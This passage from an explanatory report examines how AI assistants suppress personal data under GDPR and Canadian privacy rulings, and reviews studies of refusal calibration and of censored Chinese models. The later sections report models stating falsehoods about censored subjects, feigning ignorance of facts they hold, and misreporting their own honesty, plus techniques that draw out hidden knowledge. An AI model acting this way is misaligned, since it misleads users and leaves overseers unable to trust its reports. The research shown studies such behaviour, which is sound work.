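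noyb argues that blocking false data doesn't satisfy the accuracy duty, because the GDPR covers data that a company holds internally as well as data it shares. A block also gives nobody the right date, and it protects people only where the company applies it. Developers who used OpenAI's models through the API in 2024 had no such filter on the blocked names.

Blocking does not erase information either. If an assistant has memorized Varnholt's true birth date and a filter stops it from printing the date, the date is still in the weights. The objection to blocking is strong in this case, because the company holds real information about her that it could reveal if the filter failed.

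This argument is less convincing for fabrications. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, points out that a hallucination is new information generated by the model, not an error copied from the training data. Lawyers therefore still have to settle whether every false statement about a real person counts as personal data. If the model makes up a birthday for Varnholt because it never learned one, there may be no stored false date to erase. The remedy is to make the model decline to answer instead of guessing.

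The two duties can also conflict. Suppose a company uses unlearning to erase Varnholt's true birth date, and the assistant then invents another one, as many unlearned models do. The company would be closer to satisfying Article 17 but would have a new problem under Article 5. Training the assistant to refuse openly would prevent it from inventing a date, but the true date would remain in the model.

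noyb asks regulators to order OpenAI to delete the output about Holmen and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. Fine-tuning could stop this particular story, but the unlearning experiments suggest that it could also make the model less accurate about other people, especially if the training used false replacement answers.

OpenAI's remedy has been to give ChatGPT access to the web. It told Euronews (2025) that the Holmen complaint concerned an older version, and that online search had since improved accuracy. noyb agrees that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began to search for information about people. But it says the false data may still be in the model, and that Holmen can't be sure the output is gone for good unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

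Search helps with accuracy but can defeat the purpose of erasure. An assistant that looked up Varnholt would not have to guess her birthday, because it could find the newspaper article and quote the date she wanted removed. To protect her, it would still need a rule against sharing the date, even if its weights no longer contained it.

### Where the complaints stand

Regulators have not yet decided either complaint. According to noyb's case history, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority first tried to arrange a settlement in the birth-date case and later concluded that it did not have sole jurisdiction. The case then went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in October 2026. The Holmen complaint also moved to Ireland, and noyb still listed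 it as pending in November 2026.

The move to Ireland happened because OpenAI's European base is there. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, which made the Irish commission its lead regulator under the GDPR. No European ruling on these complaints has settled whether blocking is enough.

Another person's complaint, since settled, shows how hard erasure would be in practice. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes how someone in the Netherlands asked for a copy of all the personal data OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data has no index of people, and that searching for a specific identifier, such as an email address, would not find everything about a person. It found no trace of the complainant's address and promised to filter their verified personal data out of future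 training runs. The commission treated the matter as resolved after the complainant did not reply to its last message.

Such a filter would work like the redaction described earlier, but it would not change models that OpenAI had already trained. It would also be harder to use in Varnholt's case, because thousands of people were born on 4 March 1951, whereas an email address belongs to one person. OpenAI would have to find passages that link the date to her.

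### Privacy refusals and the Canadian investigation

ChatGPT also withholds personal information because OpenAI has trained its models to do so. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) gives the results of an inquiry by that office and three provincial regulators, which focused on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI told the regulators that it had trained these models to refuse to give private or sensitive information about people, even if anyone could find it with a search engine.

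This is close to the uniform refusal discussed earlier. But the regulators found that OpenAI's categories of private information were narrower than Canadian law's definition of personal information, which includes opinions and rumors about people. A model could therefore follow its training and still disclose information the law protects.

The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators also found that OpenAI had failed its accuracy duties. The company had tested its models on subjects such as math and history but had not assessed the general accuracy of their output about individuals. All four regulators found that it had not given people adequate ways to access, correct and delete their information. If OpenAI couldn't verify that training data belonged to a particular person, it told the person only whether their name appeared in the data, which is almost useless to someone with a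 common name.

OpenAI has since introduced more precise tools. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, OpenAI now uses web search to handle correction requests, and it can block specific personal details about a public figure while ChatGPT still gives other public information. Blocking one detail should do much less collateral harm than blocking a name. Hood's case would still be difficult, because a filter would have to detect the false accusation in any wording without blocking the true account of the same bribery.

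OpenAI also has to run a test that resembles Varnholt's case. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that the company will check whether its models refuse requests for the names or birth dates of public figures' children and other underage relatives who are not public figures themselves. Such a test should also record whether the model refuses openly or falsely says that the public figure has no children, because counting leaks would not distinguish the two.

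### Whether released models refuse the right questions

None of these regulatory documents measures how often an assistant declines a question it could have answered. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, developed a measure of this for ordinary factual questions. They define the Refusal Index as

Refusal Index = rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses and the probability that it would be wrong

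A score of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means its refusals have no such relationship to its errors.

A single answer doesn't reveal these probabilities, so Pan and colleagues question the model twice, allowing it to refuse the first time. The second time, they repeat only the questions it refused and instruct it to answer. They then sort all the questions into four groups by whether the model initially refused and whether its answer was wrong.

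To get from these counts to a correlation, they assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to refuse and one for its tendency to err. The model refuses if the first score passes a threshold and errs if the second passes another. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the program can find the value of ρ that best fits the four counts, and

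Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

Suppose a model refuses 300 of 1,000 questions and would get 600 of the 1,000 wrong if it had to answer them all. If it refused at random, it would have gotten about 180 of the 300 refused questions wrong, and the index would be 0. If it would have gotten 270 of the 300 wrong, the index would be about 0.66, and the other 30 would be questions it could answer.

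Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. More accurate models were not reliably better at choosing what to refuse. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index. The company that made the model mattered more. Anthropic's two Claude models scored highest, while all the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models scored lower than expected from their accuracy. Several generations of models have since replaced these, so the ranking may no longer hold.

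The study's more useful result for suppression comes from testing four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. In the five models with detailed results, the refusal rate varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation averaging 39% of its mean. For the index, the average was only 9%, although it reached 23% for Gemma 3 12B. A developer who removes some facts from an assistant and then adds "decline if you are unsure" to its instructions should therefore expect more refusals, but not necessarily better-chosen ones.

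The models also did worse when the prompt included a passage that contradicted itself or lacked the answer. Five open models averaged 0.48 on the index when answering questions about Wikipedia facts from memory, but 0.24 with the contradictory passages and 0.32 with those that lacked the answer. Pan and colleagues suggest that models need partial information about an answer to judge whether they know it. If that also applies to training data, a model that never saw any text on a subject might be worse at recognizing its ignorance than one that saw a little. This is speculative, because the experiment changed the prompts and not what the models had learned.

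An evaluator could use the same two rounds on an assistant trained to deny certain facts. If it first says "I don't know" and then answers correctly more often than chance, its first replies were probably false. The index alone can't show this, because it counts open refusals and claims of ignorance together. It could also give a good score to an assistant that hides its knowledge well. If the assistant kept answering wrongly in the second round, its earlier denials would be counted as sensible refusals to answer questions it didn't know.

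### Models that state falsehoods about censored subjects

The clearest evidence that released models deny facts they have learned comes from political censorship. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong religious movement and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models on 90 questions about 12 such subjects.

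GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, provided the reference facts. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers kept facts that appeared in at least three answers and checked them with a second model. This produced more than 1,500 facts. Each censored model then answered every question ten times, and another language model graded the answers.

| Model | Honesty score (0–100) | Reference facts included (%) | Answers with a false statement (%) | Refusals (%) |
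|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.0 | 82.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 44.9 | 36.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.2 | 14.1 | 45.4 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3 | 14.8 | 37.6 | 16.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.9 | 24.5 | 43.9 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 25.4 | 43.8 | 19.0 |

The honesty score rates how accurate and complete an answer is, so a model that lacked the facts would also score low. It is not the percentage of honest answers. An answer counts as containing a false statement if it contradicts at least one reference fact. Many of the remaining answers contained no false statements and were not refusals, but they left out important facts.

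Every censored model made false statements at least twice as often as it refused, but the way the researchers chose the questions favors this result. They had Qwen3-32B answer 960 questions five times each and kept the questions with the lowest accuracy. In this first round, a falsehood scored near 0 and a refusal scored 50, so questions that the model usually refused were less likely to be kept. The percentages therefore apply to questions that tend to produce falsehoods, not to everything these models say about Chinese politics.

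To show that the models had the facts, the researchers first looked for correct answers among the false ones. For 69% of the reference facts, Qwen3-32B stated the fact correctly more often than it contradicted it over ten attempts. The researchers then tried to draw out more of the facts without giving the models any information about the subjects. Before asking DeepSeek-R1 a censored question, for instance, they showed it 16 of its own correct answers to unrelated questions. Its honesty score rose from 15.3 to 76.9, and the share of answers with a false statement fell from 37.6% to 13.1%. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on general examples of honesty raised the share of facts it got right over ten attempts from 26% to 73%.

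Neither the sample answers nor the honesty examples concerned the censored subjects, so the models must have learned the facts earlier. Another technique had the model continue a text in which a censored Chinese AI and an "Unbiased AI" answer the same question. It raised DeepSeek-R1's score further, to 82.6. This is slightly weaker evidence that the model had learned the facts, because the prompt implies that the right answer will be critical of the government, and a model could guess some plausible criticisms.

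The models could also detect many of their own false answers. When shown its own answers as if another model had written them, Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and only 8% of the truthful ones. Probes of the models' internal states could also distinguish many true answers from false ones.

Asking the model whether it had been honest was much less reliable. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased. It said yes for 52% of its truthful answers but only 21% of its untruthful ones, so believing it would have been worse than guessing. When it judged the same answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 95.5% of the untruthful ones, along with 29% of the truthful ones. An assistant's own report that it was honest is therefore weak evidence about whether it is hiding Varnholt's birth date.

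In most of these answers, the models gave a false or one-sided account without claiming that they lacked information. Asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur culture, Qwen3-32B replied that the government had always been committed to protecting it. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, describe a similar answer from a later Qwen model, which praised China's public discourse instead of refusing to answer. They warn that programs that search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" can't detect this kind of evasion. Several of the unlearning studies measured refusals with such programs, so they could have missed it.

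The developers' training probably caused most of the falsehoods, since a little unrelated fine-tuning or a few sample answers removed so many. This is less certain than the presence of the facts in the models, because the models may also have learned some official claims from Chinese news sites in their pretraining data. If so, they would contain two conflicting accounts, and the later training would have determined which one they give.

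These results show that a model trained to suppress an answer can retain the fact while telling millions of people something false. They don't show how often privacy training has this effect. Censors want the model to give a particular account of events, so their training rewards it for stating that account. The privacy method most similar to this is counterfactual training. But a developer who trains an assistant to protect Varnholt's birthday normally has no other date they want it to give, so they can reward it for declining to answer.
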